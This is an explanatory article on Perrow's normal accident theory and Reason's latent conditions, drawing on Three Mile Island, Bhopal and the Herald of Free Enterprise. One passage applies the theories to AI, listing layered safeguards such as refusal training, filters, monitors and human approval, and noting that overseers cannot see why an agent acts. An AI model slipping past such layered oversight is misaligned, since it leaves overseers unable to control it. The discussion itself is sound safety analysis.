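# Perrow's normal accidents and Reason's latent conditions: two theories of why complex systems fail, and which fits AI

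## Why did researchers stop explaining accidents by operator error?

Normal accident theory and the theory of latent conditions both try to explain why complex and dangerous systems, such as nuclear plants, ferries and airliners, sometimes fail disastrously. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984. He argued that in some systems an occasional serious accident is unavoidable, because small failures will sooner or later combine in ways that nobody could have foreseen. The British psychologist James Reason published his theory from 1990 onwards. He argued that accidents arise from weaknesses that designers, managers and regulators leave in a system long beforehand, and that an organization can find and correct many of them. Both men argued against the simpler explanation that most accidents happen because somebody at the controls made a mistake.

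### The operator-error explanation

On the simpler view, an inquiry ends at the last person who touched the controls, such as the pilot, the train driver or the technician on shift. Investigators work backwards from the damage until they reach a point where someone could have prevented it by acting differently, and they name that person's action as the cause. *Perspectives on Human Error* lists the remedies that usually follow from this diagnosis: removing the person, retraining the others, urging everybody to try harder, and regimenting the work with policies, procedures and automation.

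*State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of sixty years of research on human error, dates the rise of operator error as an explanation for accidents to the 1970s, after disasters such as the collision of two airliners at Tenerife. Before then, investigators had looked mainly for broken equipment. Experts still commonly attribute between 50 and 90 per cent of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry, and the American road safety agency assigns 94 per cent of crashes to the driver.

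Psychologists had found a flaw in such figures well before they became popular. In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, working at a medical laboratory of the US Army Air Force, studied the B-17 bomber, which crash-landed unusually often. The switches for the wing flaps and the landing gear were identical, sat next to each other, and were used in succession during the busiest minutes of the flight. Pilots who meant to move the flaps were retracting the wheels. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to the landing gear control and a wedge to the flap control. In 1947 Fitts and Jones reported that practically all Air Force pilots, however skilled, sometimes made errors with their cockpit controls, which made individual carelessness a poor explanation. They traced many of these errors to the design of the cockpit. According to Read and colleagues, the errors virtually disappeared once designers acted on this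 work.

The idea spread beyond cockpits after a run of disasters: the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in 1987 and the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Wreathall (2025), in *Professor James T. Reason C.B.E. 1938-2025*, recalls that people at first blamed "human error" for all of them. But most of these systems had elaborate safety equipment. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, pointed out that engineers had by then largely protected many such technologies against any single failure by a person or a part. If so, one person's slip cannot be the whole explanation, and something else must already have been wrong.

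The car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The British government's record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the number of dead as 193. The crew had plainly failed to shut the doors, and an investigator could have stopped there. Reason adds that the crew was too small and had too much to do, that managers were pressing them to keep to a strict timetable for docking at Dover, and that an unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had left the ship lying nose-down. The official inquiry concluded that the people on the spot had inherited defects that others had created through poor design, conflicting goals and bad management decisions. The inquiry into the fire at King's Cross underground station in London came to the same view a year later. Reason regarded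 the two reports as a dramatic reversal of the usual practice.

Reason also cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. It identified 387 root causes and classed 52 per cent as human performance, 33 per cent as design and 7 per cent as manufacturing. Human performance covered more than operator error. Its largest item, at 43 per cent of the category, was deficient procedures or documentation, which are seldom the work of the person at the controls. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of all the root causes. He does not show his calculation, but the figure matches a single item, failure to follow procedures, which made up 16 per cent of the human performance category. Including lack of knowledge or training, and miscommunication, would raise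 the operators' share to about 21 per cent. The share depends a good deal on who classifies the causes, but on either count most of them did not originate with operators.

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow argued that operators remained a popular culprit because blaming them served the interests of owners and managers. They would rather call an accident a freak event, because nobody is liable for one. If they can't, they blame a one-off fault, such as an operator's mistake, because they can correct it and keep the system running. The company that built the Three Mile Island reactor blamed the operators at a press conference two months after the accident. Perrow replied that the operators had done what at least some experts had recommended months earlier.

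Researchers moved away from explaining accidents by operator error sooner than other people did. At a NATO conference on human error in the early 1980s, some participants already doubted that "human error" was a useful category. Read and colleagues find that this doubt has still not reached the press or the courts. Shaba (2015) observes in *What can we learn from the various non-technical accident causation theories?* that even engineers tend to look first at the hardware and the front-line staff.

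### Turner and the incubation of disasters

Downer (2010) notes in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that until the late 1970s the causes of technological disasters were left almost entirely to engineers. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, was among the first social scientists to study them. He read the reports of public inquiries into British accidents over an eleven-year period, then published a paper on three of the disasters in 1976 and the book *Man-made Disasters* in 1978. He repeatedly found that there had been warnings before the disaster and that the people who could have acted on them had not. He called such disasters failures of foresight.

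Turner's central idea was that disasters incubate. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, describes the sequence he proposed. An organization begins with settled beliefs about its hazards and with precautions to match. Over an incubation period, often years long, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misread them. Then a precipitating event exposes the gap in the precautions, the disaster begins at once, and rescuers improvise. Finally, an inquiry reports, and people adjust their beliefs and rules to account for what happened.

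Aberfan, a mining village in South Wales, was the site of one of the three disasters in Turner's 1976 paper. *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* (McLean, 2009) describes how a tip of colliery waste 500 feet above the village started to slide at 9.15 on the morning of 21 October 1966, with schools directly below it. The slide killed 144 people, most of them children. The American Geophysical Union's blog site (AGU, 2016) describes an earlier large slide, in December 1939 after heavy rain, at a colliery only five miles away, and the official tribunal filled almost 100 pages with earlier cases. People outside the responsible organizations had also anticipated the accident, and Turner counted the disregard of outsiders among the most common features of incubation.

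Another was what he called the decoy, a real problem that draws attention away from a worse one. In 1968 a train struck a long, slow road transporter on a level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire. The haulage company had taken care over the risk of electricity arcing from the overhead wire, but had never considered that the vehicle might still be on the track when a train came.

The last person's error therefore explained little. When so many predisposing factors have piled up, Turner wrote, "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant", because some other slip would have set off the disaster. He added that one person can rarely cause a disaster without unwitting help from a large organization. A wrong assumption held near the top of a hierarchy does far more damage than the same assumption held by one worker, because the organization passes it down in an orderly way and backs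 it with money, staff and authority.

Warnings, however, are much easier to recognize after an accident. Perrow's example was the American nuclear industry, whose companies were sending their regulator some 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety. Nobody had a workable system for analysing them. An investigator can find the relevant report after an accident, but that does not show that anybody could have picked it out before. Perrow later also objected that accident investigators examine only the systems that failed and leave out similar ones that did not. This is a weakness in Turner's method, because disaster inquiries do not show how many organizations ignore just as many warnings and come to no harm. Turner recognized at least part of the problem and cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

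### Hazards and safeguards

Perrow and Reason both take for granted some vocabulary from safety engineering, and an ordinary kitchen supplies an example of each term.

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a pan of hot oil on the stove. A safeguard is anything people add to stop a hazard from causing harm. It may be a check, a procedure, a monitor or a device such as a smoke alarm. Reason calls a safeguard a "defence".

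Redundancy means having more components than a job needs, so that another can take over when one fails. A second smoke alarm on the same ceiling is redundant. Defence in depth means placing several safeguards one behind another so that no single failure causes harm. In a kitchen, for example, the stove cuts out when it overheats. If it fails to, the smoke alarm sounds, and if the cook cannot put the fire out with a blanket, a fire door stops it from spreading to the rest of the house.

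In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards at once. If a house's two smoke alarms both run off the mains, one power cut disables both. Suppose each alarm has a fault of its own on one day in 100. If those faults are independent, both alarms are out of action on one day in 10,000. If there is also a power cut on one day in 500, both are out of action on about 21 days in 10,000, roughly twenty times as often. A third mains-powered alarm would barely change that figure.

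### Perrow and Reason

Charles Perrow (1925–2019) was a sociologist who studied organizations before he turned to accidents. He was already known for *Complex Organizations* (1972) when he obtained transcripts concerning Three Mile Island. By his own account, he took less than thirty days to write a 45-page paper that also covered tanker collisions, aircraft and chemical plants. His 1981 article grew out of this interest, and *Normal Accidents* (1984) extended the argument to a wide range of risky technologies.

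Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summarizes the example that opens Perrow's book, a missed interview. That morning, the coffee pot cracks, the car keys are behind a locked door, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and a strike has stopped the buses. Each failure is trivial, and each had a backup. Perrow blames the way the parts of the whole arrangement are connected, rather than any single failure or the person who left the keys inside.

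James Reason (1938–2025) came to study accidents through everyday mistakes. He wrote his doctorate on motion sickness and became professor of psychology at Manchester in 1977. By then a domestic mishap had changed his subject. Flight Safety Australia's *This man may have saved your life* quotes his account of making tea in the early 1970s while a noisy cat demanded to be fed, and putting a large spoonful of cat food into the teapot. The error did not look random to him, because two familiar routines had changed places. He later asked students to keep diaries of their everyday errors, and learned to separate slips, in which a routine action goes wrong, from lapses of memory and from mistakes, in which the action goes to plan but the plan is bad. His main books on accidents are *Human Error* (1990) and *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Although he had spent years cataloguing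 individual errors, he did much to persuade industry to look elsewhere for the causes of accidents.

Reason credited Turner with laying the groundwork for the study of organizational breakdown, and the weaknesses Reason called latent closely resemble Turner's incubating events. Perrow seems to have written without knowing Turner's work. When he later commented on it, he saw little in common with his own, saying that Turner's strength was culture while his own concern was structure.

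Reason and Perrow disagreed about whether the people who run a complex and dangerous system can find its weaknesses before those weaknesses combine into a disaster. Reason thought they largely can, given enough access and knowledge. Perrow thought that in some systems no amount of searching, training or added safeguards will prevent every such combination.

People now ask this about AI because AI developers rely on defence in depth, much as the designers of nuclear plants did. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor it with other software, and have a person approve the riskier steps. Reason warned in 1990 that cheap computing power was distancing operators from the processes they nominally controlled, leaving them little to do most of the time but watch. Somebody who supervises an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, is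 in much the same position, and has no gauge that shows why the model did what it did. If the agent does harm, the person who approved the step will be the easiest one to blame. Reason's theory implies that developers should focus on finding the weaknesses that led to the approval, while Perrow's implies that there may be some uses for which they should not deploy such systems at all.

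## What does Perrow mean by a normal accident?

Perrow thinks people should not run some systems at all because of the way small failures can combine. *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001), his encyclopedia entry on the theory, starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. There can be faults in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Safeguards cope with most single failures, but occasionally two or more interact in a way that no designer anticipated and no training covered. The interaction can defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators. If there is also little time or room to recover, the failure spreads until part or all of the system fails.

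Perrow called such an event a system accident, or a normal accident. He called it "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, not because it happens often. The reading notes *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) reproduce his comparison with death, which is normal for us even though we only do it once. He considered system accidents uncommon, even rare. In his 1981 article, however, he had called them "infrequent, but far from rare" and expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years.

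A rare event can still be almost inevitable across a whole industry. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor has one chance in 1,000 of a system accident in any year. Over forty years, a single reactor has about a 4 per cent chance of an accident, but seventy reactors have about a 94 per cent chance of at least one. The same arithmetic holds for any accident whose probability stays above zero, including kinds that engineers fully understand. Perrow argues that system accidents differ because the remaining risk comes from combinations nobody has thought of, so better training and equipment can reduce it but not remove it.

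### Complex interactions

Perrow divided the interactions between a system's parts into linear and complex ones. A linear interaction is either an expected part of the normal production sequence or one outside it that people can plainly see. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, for example, the crane operator knows at once what will happen. A complex interaction is unplanned or unfamiliar, and the operators can't see it or can't understand it at the time. It can also involve a connection that a designer intended but that people use so rarely they have forgotten it exists.

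One of Perrow's examples is the oil tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped over a sunken wreck near New Orleans. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place. The gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and flowed faster, then leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew had felt only a slight jar and had no reason to expect oil in the engine room. They turned water hoses on the fire, which spread it. When trained firefighters later opened a door, a series of explosions drove them back. The explosions came from three small, supposedly empty gas tanks that somebody had stored just inside the door, but the firefighters thought the oil was producing explosive gas and gave up on that part of the ship.

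Perrow listed eight features that make complex interactions more likely, each with its linear opposite.

| Complex | Linear |
|---|---|
| Parts are close together | Parts are far apart |
| One part serves several others | Each part serves one other |
| Subsystems connect with one another | Subsystems are separate |
| Substitutes are scarce | Substitutes are easy to find |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
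| Controls have several functions and affect one another | Each control has one function |
| Operators infer the system's state from indirect signs | Operators have direct information |
| People understand the process only partly | People understand the process well |

A part that serves several others can cause common-cause failures. Feedback loops often save money. For instance, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, but then a fault in either stage can disturb the other.

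False warnings of a Soviet missile attack illustrate the danger of indirect information. The warnings reached several American command posts, and Strategic Air Command crews started their engines. A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that routed messages to the posts had caused them. The equipment constantly sent a test message in the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set at zero, and the chip changed the zero to a two. Staff at NORAD, the air defence headquarters, knew what they had told the equipment to send but had no display of what it was sending.

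These features are matters of degree. Perrow stressed that linear interactions predominate in every system, and that even a highly complex system has only a few complex ones. He also did not use "complex" to mean large or technically advanced. He classed F-16 fighter manufacturing as linear because its many difficult steps follow one another in a known order.

### Tight coupling

Interactive complexity explains why operators may fail to understand a disturbance, and tight coupling explains why it spreads before they can work it out. Tight coupling is a term from mechanics, and *when accidents are normal* quotes Perrow as saying it means that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items". In 1981 he had used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as if they meant the same thing, but the book treats them as separate properties and gives a second list.

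| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Steps have a fixed order | People can change the order |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods are available |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Some slack |
| Designers must provide buffers and redundancy in advance | People can find them on the spot |
| Few substitutes, all planned beforehand | Unplanned substitutes turn up |

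In the type of reactor at Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry within two or three minutes of losing their water. In two rival designs, this took 15 and 30 minutes. Even so, the staff had some room to improvise. They kept coolant moving through the damaged reactor with two pumps that weren't designed for the job. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

Perrow lists scarce substitutes as a feature of both interactive complexity and tight coupling, so the two properties are not fully independent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that tightly coupled design itself leads to interactive complexity. Coupling can also be hard to judge in advance. Perrow admitted that before the year 2000 he and many others had overestimated how tightly coupled the world's computer systems were. Many failures occurred when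 the date changed, but they stayed isolated.

### The interaction and coupling chart

Perrow combined the two properties in a chart with four cells and placed some two dozen kinds of system on it. These are examples from each cell:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening, but they cannot isolate the failed part, so other parts fail too. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but they seldom cause disaster, because another teacher can take over a class, students can take courses in various orders, and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and work can wait while somebody repairs it. In a nuclear plant,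 the interactions are hard to understand and operators lack the time to understand them. Perrow puts chemical plants, aircraft and space missions in the same category.

Systems can move across the chart. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules kept aircraft further apart and in narrow lanes. Perrow also thought the jet engine was more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Commercial pressure can push a system the other way, as when the captain of the tanker Torrey Canyon took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands to catch the tide. The route saved about six hours, but it took the ship closer to rocks and fishing boats and left less room to correct a mistake. The ship ran aground and spilled 100,000 tons of oil.

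A system may even become more complex and tightly coupled during an accident. SINTEF's *organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from a Norwegian research institute, describes a blow-out at Snorre A, an offshore platform. The people planning work on a well had not thought it especially complex. Then gas began to escape through the seabed. The crew needed more drilling mud to control the well, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas. They also needed the main power supply to pump the mud, but it was off because it too might have ignited the gas. If complexity and coupling can rise this quickly, a system's usual position on the chart is an uncertain guide to how it will behave in an emergency.

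The positions are also uncertain because the lists set no threshold at which a system becomes complex or tightly coupled. Some critics find the terms too vague to test. Perrow was inconsistent about marine transport: the chart has it on the linear side, but the text of *Accidents, Normal* includes it among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

### System accidents and component failure accidents

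In a component failure accident, one failure leads to others in a sequence that engineers expected or could easily have worked out. In a system accident, two or more failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. The distinction depends on whether people could foresee and understand the sequence, not on how many parts broke or how many people died. In 1981 Perrow allowed that a normal accident could start from a single failure if it led to events nobody had imagined.

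Engineers can foresee many component failure accidents by asking how each part might fail and what would follow. SINTEF points out that this method is hard to apply to combinations of failures because there are so many. Operators at Three Mile Island estimated that their plant had one or two thousand valves. Among 1,000 valves there are about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four. Most of these combinations are harmless, but no analyst could examine them all to find the dangerous ones.

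By Perrow's definition, most famous disasters were not system accidents. He excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) also excluded Fukushima, because the company that ran the plant had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He recalled predicting in 1984 that a major nuclear disaster would happen within a decade. Chernobyl followed two years later, but by his classification it does not support the theory. Much of the evidence for the theory therefore has to come from Three Mile Island.

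### Three Mile Island in sequence

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania heated water in a sealed, high-pressure primary circuit. Steam generators transferred the heat to a secondary circuit, whose steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer held a cushion of steam that kept the pressure in the primary circuit steady, and a relief valve on top could release excess pressure.

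Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, probably because of a faulty valve in the water purification equipment. The turbine shut down automatically. Emergency pumps started, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines blocked their water. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier and, on Perrow's account, had not reopened them. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed, and the operator missed the other.

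With less heat leaving the primary circuit, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, although radioactive decay continued to produce heat. At 13 seconds the pressure was low enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. The company had added a light for this valve to the control panel after an earlier failure, but the light showed only whether the valve had received a signal to open or close. It indicated "closed", so the operators believed the valve had shut.

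Perrow counted four failures up to this point: the loss of feedwater, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three of the four were in safeguards. He argued that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, issued eight days after the accident, divides up the events differently and lists six human, design and mechanical failures.

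About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, an emergency system that pumped some 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary circuit. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer climbing. They had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion they would struggle to control the pressure and might damage the plant. Within a few minutes they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

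That response made things worse because the level in the pressurizer no longer showed how much water was in the reactor. No gauge measured the water covering the core. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so such a gauge seemed unnecessary. The staff relied on the pressurizer level instead. As the pressure fell, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level therefore rose while the circuit as a whole was losing water. By trying to lower the level, the operators left even less water to cool the core.

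Other signs of a leak each had an innocent explanation. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe was usually hot. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the computer printout fell as much as an hour and a half behind. When the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, the operators turned them off to protect them. At 6:22 a.m. somebody closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Perrow credited a new arrival with the idea, though the operators' testimony conflicts. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and more than half of the core eventually melted. According to the NRC, the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

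The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection running. It accepted that their error was decisive, but held that it did not explain the fundamental causes. Perrow went further in defending the operators, arguing that they had to decide about the injection before anyone could know that reducing it was wrong. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same choice in 1977, and did no damage because their reactor was running at 9 per cent of capacity. After Three Mile Island, the manufacturer told plants to keep the injection on. Within months the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the old ones were largely restored. This is good evidence that the operators faced a real dilemma and had not simply been careless.

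Perrow's account of the accident as an interaction of four failures is less secure. An operator found and opened the closed emergency valves after eight minutes. The delay distracted the crew but had no significant effect on the damage. The other three failures, the stuck valve, the misleading light and the reduced injection, were enough to damage the core. Part of this sequence had also happened earlier at Davis-Besse, and the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins later read the accident as an ordinary failure of management to act on such warnings.

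Perrow's own writing also poses a difficulty. In 2012 he defined a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone tries very hard to play safe. Yet *Accidents, Normal* concedes that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard. He answered that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. The events of one morning cannot establish that claim, because it is about what the system made possible.

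### Central control or local discretion?

Perrow argued that better management cannot easily prevent normal accidents, because complex and tightly coupled systems make contradictory demands on an organization. Tight coupling requires central control because trouble spreads fast, only the people at the top can see the whole system, and everyone else must carry out rehearsed responses without stopping to argue. But when the parts interact in complex ways, the people nearest the equipment are the most likely to make sense of an odd combination of small faults, and they need the discretion to depart from the manual.

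A dam needs only central control, a university needs only local discretion, and an assembly line can work with either. A nuclear plant needs both central control and local discretion at once. At Three Mile Island, the rule against filling the pressurizer was a form of central control. Experts had written it in advance so that operators could act quickly. By obeying it, the crew helped destroy the core. In a different accident, a crew that ignored the rule on its own judgement might have wrecked the pipes. Perrow had considered how an organization might combine quick obedience with independent diagnosis, and concluded that "we could not find a way to have both".

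Perrow found that organizations running risky systems usually relied too much on central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer. He also feared that if safety required instant obedience, a society that wanted such technologies might have to accept harsh, authoritarian workplaces to run them.

The dilemma holds only if one organization cannot be both centralized and decentralized. Researchers who studied American aircraft carriers dispute this. They describe crews that follow a strict hierarchy in quiet periods and defer to whoever knows most when the deck is busy. But switching between the two is easier when people can tell which kind of situation they are in, and the operators at Three Mile Island could not tell which kind they were in.

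### Abandon, scale back or redesign

Perrow concluded that society should abandon, sharply scale back, or completely redesign systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. A redesign would make their interactions more linear and their coupling looser. A system's potential for catastrophe is separate from its place on the chart. A university is complex but threatens nobody's life, while Bhopal, which was not a system accident, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by the estimates Perrow used.

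In 1984 Perrow proposed abandoning nuclear weapons and large nuclear power stations. He had argued in 1981 that the United States could manage without nuclear power, which supplied about 12 per cent of its electricity, because other plants had more than twice that much spare capacity. The case for abandoning a technology depends partly on what could replace it, so the case can change even if the technology stays equally dangerous.

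Scaling back means smaller plants and smaller stocks of dangerous material, further from where people live. After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None became a catastrophe, because other conditions needed for one were missing, such as wind in the wrong direction or a crowded neighbourhood with no warning. Perrow inferred that catastrophes are hard to produce. If so, moving a plant away from a city can prevent a catastrophe even when nobody can prevent the accident.

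Redesigning a system usually makes it somewhat less efficient. Perrow cited reports that Canada's reactors were more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. He also favoured modular systems, in which a failure in one module does not spread to the rest and engineers can test each module separately. Some changes would be simple. For example, he saw no engineering need to keep pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants, where a power failure could cause an accident.

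Dulac and colleagues call Perrow too pessimistic and object that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. They recommend simpler and less tightly coupled designs. But Perrow recommended these too. He noted that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had since become less so, and he allowed that nuclear plants might eventually follow. The remaining disagreement is over how far redesign can go. In a reactor, redesign has a physical limit because the used fuel keeps producing heat for days after the chain reaction stops, and any design has to remove that heat.

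## How does Reason explain accidents by latent conditions?

Perrow traced accidents to the connections between a system's parts, while Reason traced them to decisions people had made long before, often in offices far from the equipment. Reason set out this explanation in his 1990 paper for the Royal Society and restated it for doctors in *Human error* (2000), an article in the British Medical Journal.

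### Active failures and latent conditions

An active failure is an error or rule violation by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot, a nurse or a control room operator. Its effect is immediate. A latent condition is a weakness that existed well before the accident. It may do no harm for years, until it combines with an active failure, a technical fault or unusual circumstances. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff create most latent conditions.

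Both active failures and latent conditions were present on the Herald of Free Enterprise. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the bow doors, was asleep in his cabin when the ship left Zeebrugge, and the first officer had gone up to the wheelhouse without waiting to see them closed. These were active failures. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the American engineer Nancy Leveson describes the conditions behind them. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no light to show whether they were open. The car deck had no dividers, so water could spread freely. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed from Dover with its bow doors open and arrived safely, so open doors alone were not enough to sink such a ship.

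Reason first called these weaknesses latent failures. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of Reason's accident models, credits the change to "latent conditions" to Reason's colleague John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. Wreathall argued that a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. For instance, the Herald's designers had a good reason to leave the car deck open, since it let vehicles drive on and off easily.

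Some latent conditions make errors more likely by leaving staff tired, rushed, inexperienced or badly equipped. Others weaken a safeguard directly. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004) cites a fatal train crash at Waterfall, Australia, in 2003. The train had a foot pedal that was supposed to stop it if the driver collapsed, but the weight of the driver's legs could hold the pedal in its running position. The defect was present on every journey but made no difference while the driver was conscious.

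### From a management decision to an unsafe act

Reason and Wreathall sketched the first version of the model on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. Reason thought that he had to say what ought to go right in an organization before he could explain what went wrong. Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes and Reason put holes in them. The planes stood for five things that any productive organization needs:

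- decision makers, who set goals and divide up money, equipment, people and time
- line managers, who carry out those decisions in departments such as training and maintenance
- preconditions for good work, such as reliable equipment and skilled, alert staff
- the work itself
- safeguards

A bad decision at the top takes a different form at each level below, as it did at Bhopal, one of the disasters Reason had in mind. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, demand for methyl isocyanate, the poisonous chemical the plant made, fell sharply after 1981. The parent company, Union Carbide, pressed its Indian managers to reduce their losses but did not tell them how. They halved the maintenance and operating staff and abolished the post of second-shift supervisor. Many skilled workers left, and the plant replaced them with unskilled workers or not at all.

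On the night of the accident, a fairly new worker was washing out pipes without a supervisor. He reportedly knew that the valves leaked. The maintenance department should have inserted a metal disk in the pipe as a backup, but the maintenance sheet did not mention the disk, and the person responsible had not turned up. Water got into a tank of the chemical and set off a violent reaction.

The safeguards should then have contained the gas. But managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration to save money and had raised the threshold of the temperature alarm from 11°C to 20°C to match. The gas reached the scrubber, a device for neutralizing leaks, at nearly two and a half times the pressure it could handle. It escaped from a stack 108 feet high, but the water curtain meant to bring it down reached only 40 to 50 feet. Union Carbide's lawyers argued that a saboteur had let the water in, but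 the safeguards were in the same poor state whether or not that was true.

Reason explains why managers who care about safety still make such decisions. Spending on production brings quick and fairly certain results, while spending on safety brings an absence of accidents, which is hard to notice. Because chance plays a large part in accidents, a manager can cut the safety budget for years without any visible penalty. When bad news arrives, managers may blame careless operators and point to the safety devices they have installed.

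Causes and effects at different levels do not match one to one. Poor training can lead to several problems among the staff, and one problem, such as time pressure, can come from bad scheduling, unworkable procedures or neglected maintenance. An investigator therefore cannot identify the decision that caused an unsafe act from the act alone. Some accidents involve no unsafe act by front-line staff. The crew of the space shuttle Challenger, for example, did nothing wrong. After studying such cases, Reason added a second path to his model, which runs directly from management decisions to weakened safeguards.

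### Resident pathogens

Reason had studied medicine for two years before turning to psychology. He compared latent conditions to resident pathogens, microbes that live in the body without causing illness until something else, such as stress, gives them the opportunity. The comparison led him to five assumptions:

1. The more latent conditions a system has, the more likely an accident is.
2. Complex, tightly coupled and opaque systems have more of them, a point for which he cited Perrow. But a simpler system needs fewer to produce an accident, because it has fewer safeguards.
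3. The higher a person's position in an organization, the more opportunity that person has to create them.
4. Nobody can foresee every event that might trigger an accident, but people with enough access and knowledge can assess the latent conditions.
5. Safety specialists should therefore put more effort into finding and removing latent conditions than into preventing active failures.

The argument depends most on the fourth assumption. Suppose a plant has 20 latent conditions and an accident happens when two particular ones coincide. There are 190 possible pairs. If inspectors remove ten of the conditions, only 45 pairs remain, so they have eliminated about three quarters of the pairs without knowing which one was dangerous. But the ten conditions they found may have been the obvious ones, and the dangerous pair may be among the 45.

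In 2000 Reason called latent conditions "inevitable", meaning that every organization will always have some, because any major decision can introduce them, even a good one. He still claimed that people can find a particular latent condition and correct it before it does harm. But a correction is also a decision and may introduce a new weakness, so the search never ends. Reason could therefore promise that there would be fewer accidents, but not that there would be none.

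Organizations also have to fix the weaknesses they find. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide's own auditors had reported leaking valves, pipe cleaning without the metal disks, faulty pressure gauges and a water curtain that needed strengthening, but nobody made the changes they recommended. Reason borrowed the sociologist Ron Westrum's classification of how organizations respond to such warnings. Some deny bad news or punish whoever brings it. Others repair the particular fault and ignore its wider implications, and the best ones reform the system that produced it.

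In 1990 Reason wrote that his comparison was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were too vague. He saw a resemblance to accident proneness, the idea that certain people are especially likely to have accidents. Researchers discredited that idea when they found that the membership of the group with the most accidents kept changing. Reason wrote that his comparison would be discredited too if people could identify latent conditions only after an accident. To avoid this, researchers would need to find general indicators of a system's health, comparable to blood pressure, and show that these were connected with accidents in many kinds of system.

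He had little evidence of that sort. He cited a 1983 study by Kjellén of safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. Top managers' concern with safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by an effective safety information system. This suggests that the way an organization is run affects its safety, but it doesn't suggest that anyone can predict accidents by counting latent conditions. In 2006 Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the later version of his model, and said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense.

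### The nuclear industry data

Reason took his main figures from the industry analysis of nuclear plant events. He put the operators' share of the root causes at about 8 per cent, but said that people had caused at least 92 per cent in one way or another, counting faults in design and manufacturing. He attributed most of these to maintenance or to decisions by the organization and its managers. Two other studies also found that maintenance errors played a major part in events at nuclear plants. The most common human problem was leaving out a necessary step.

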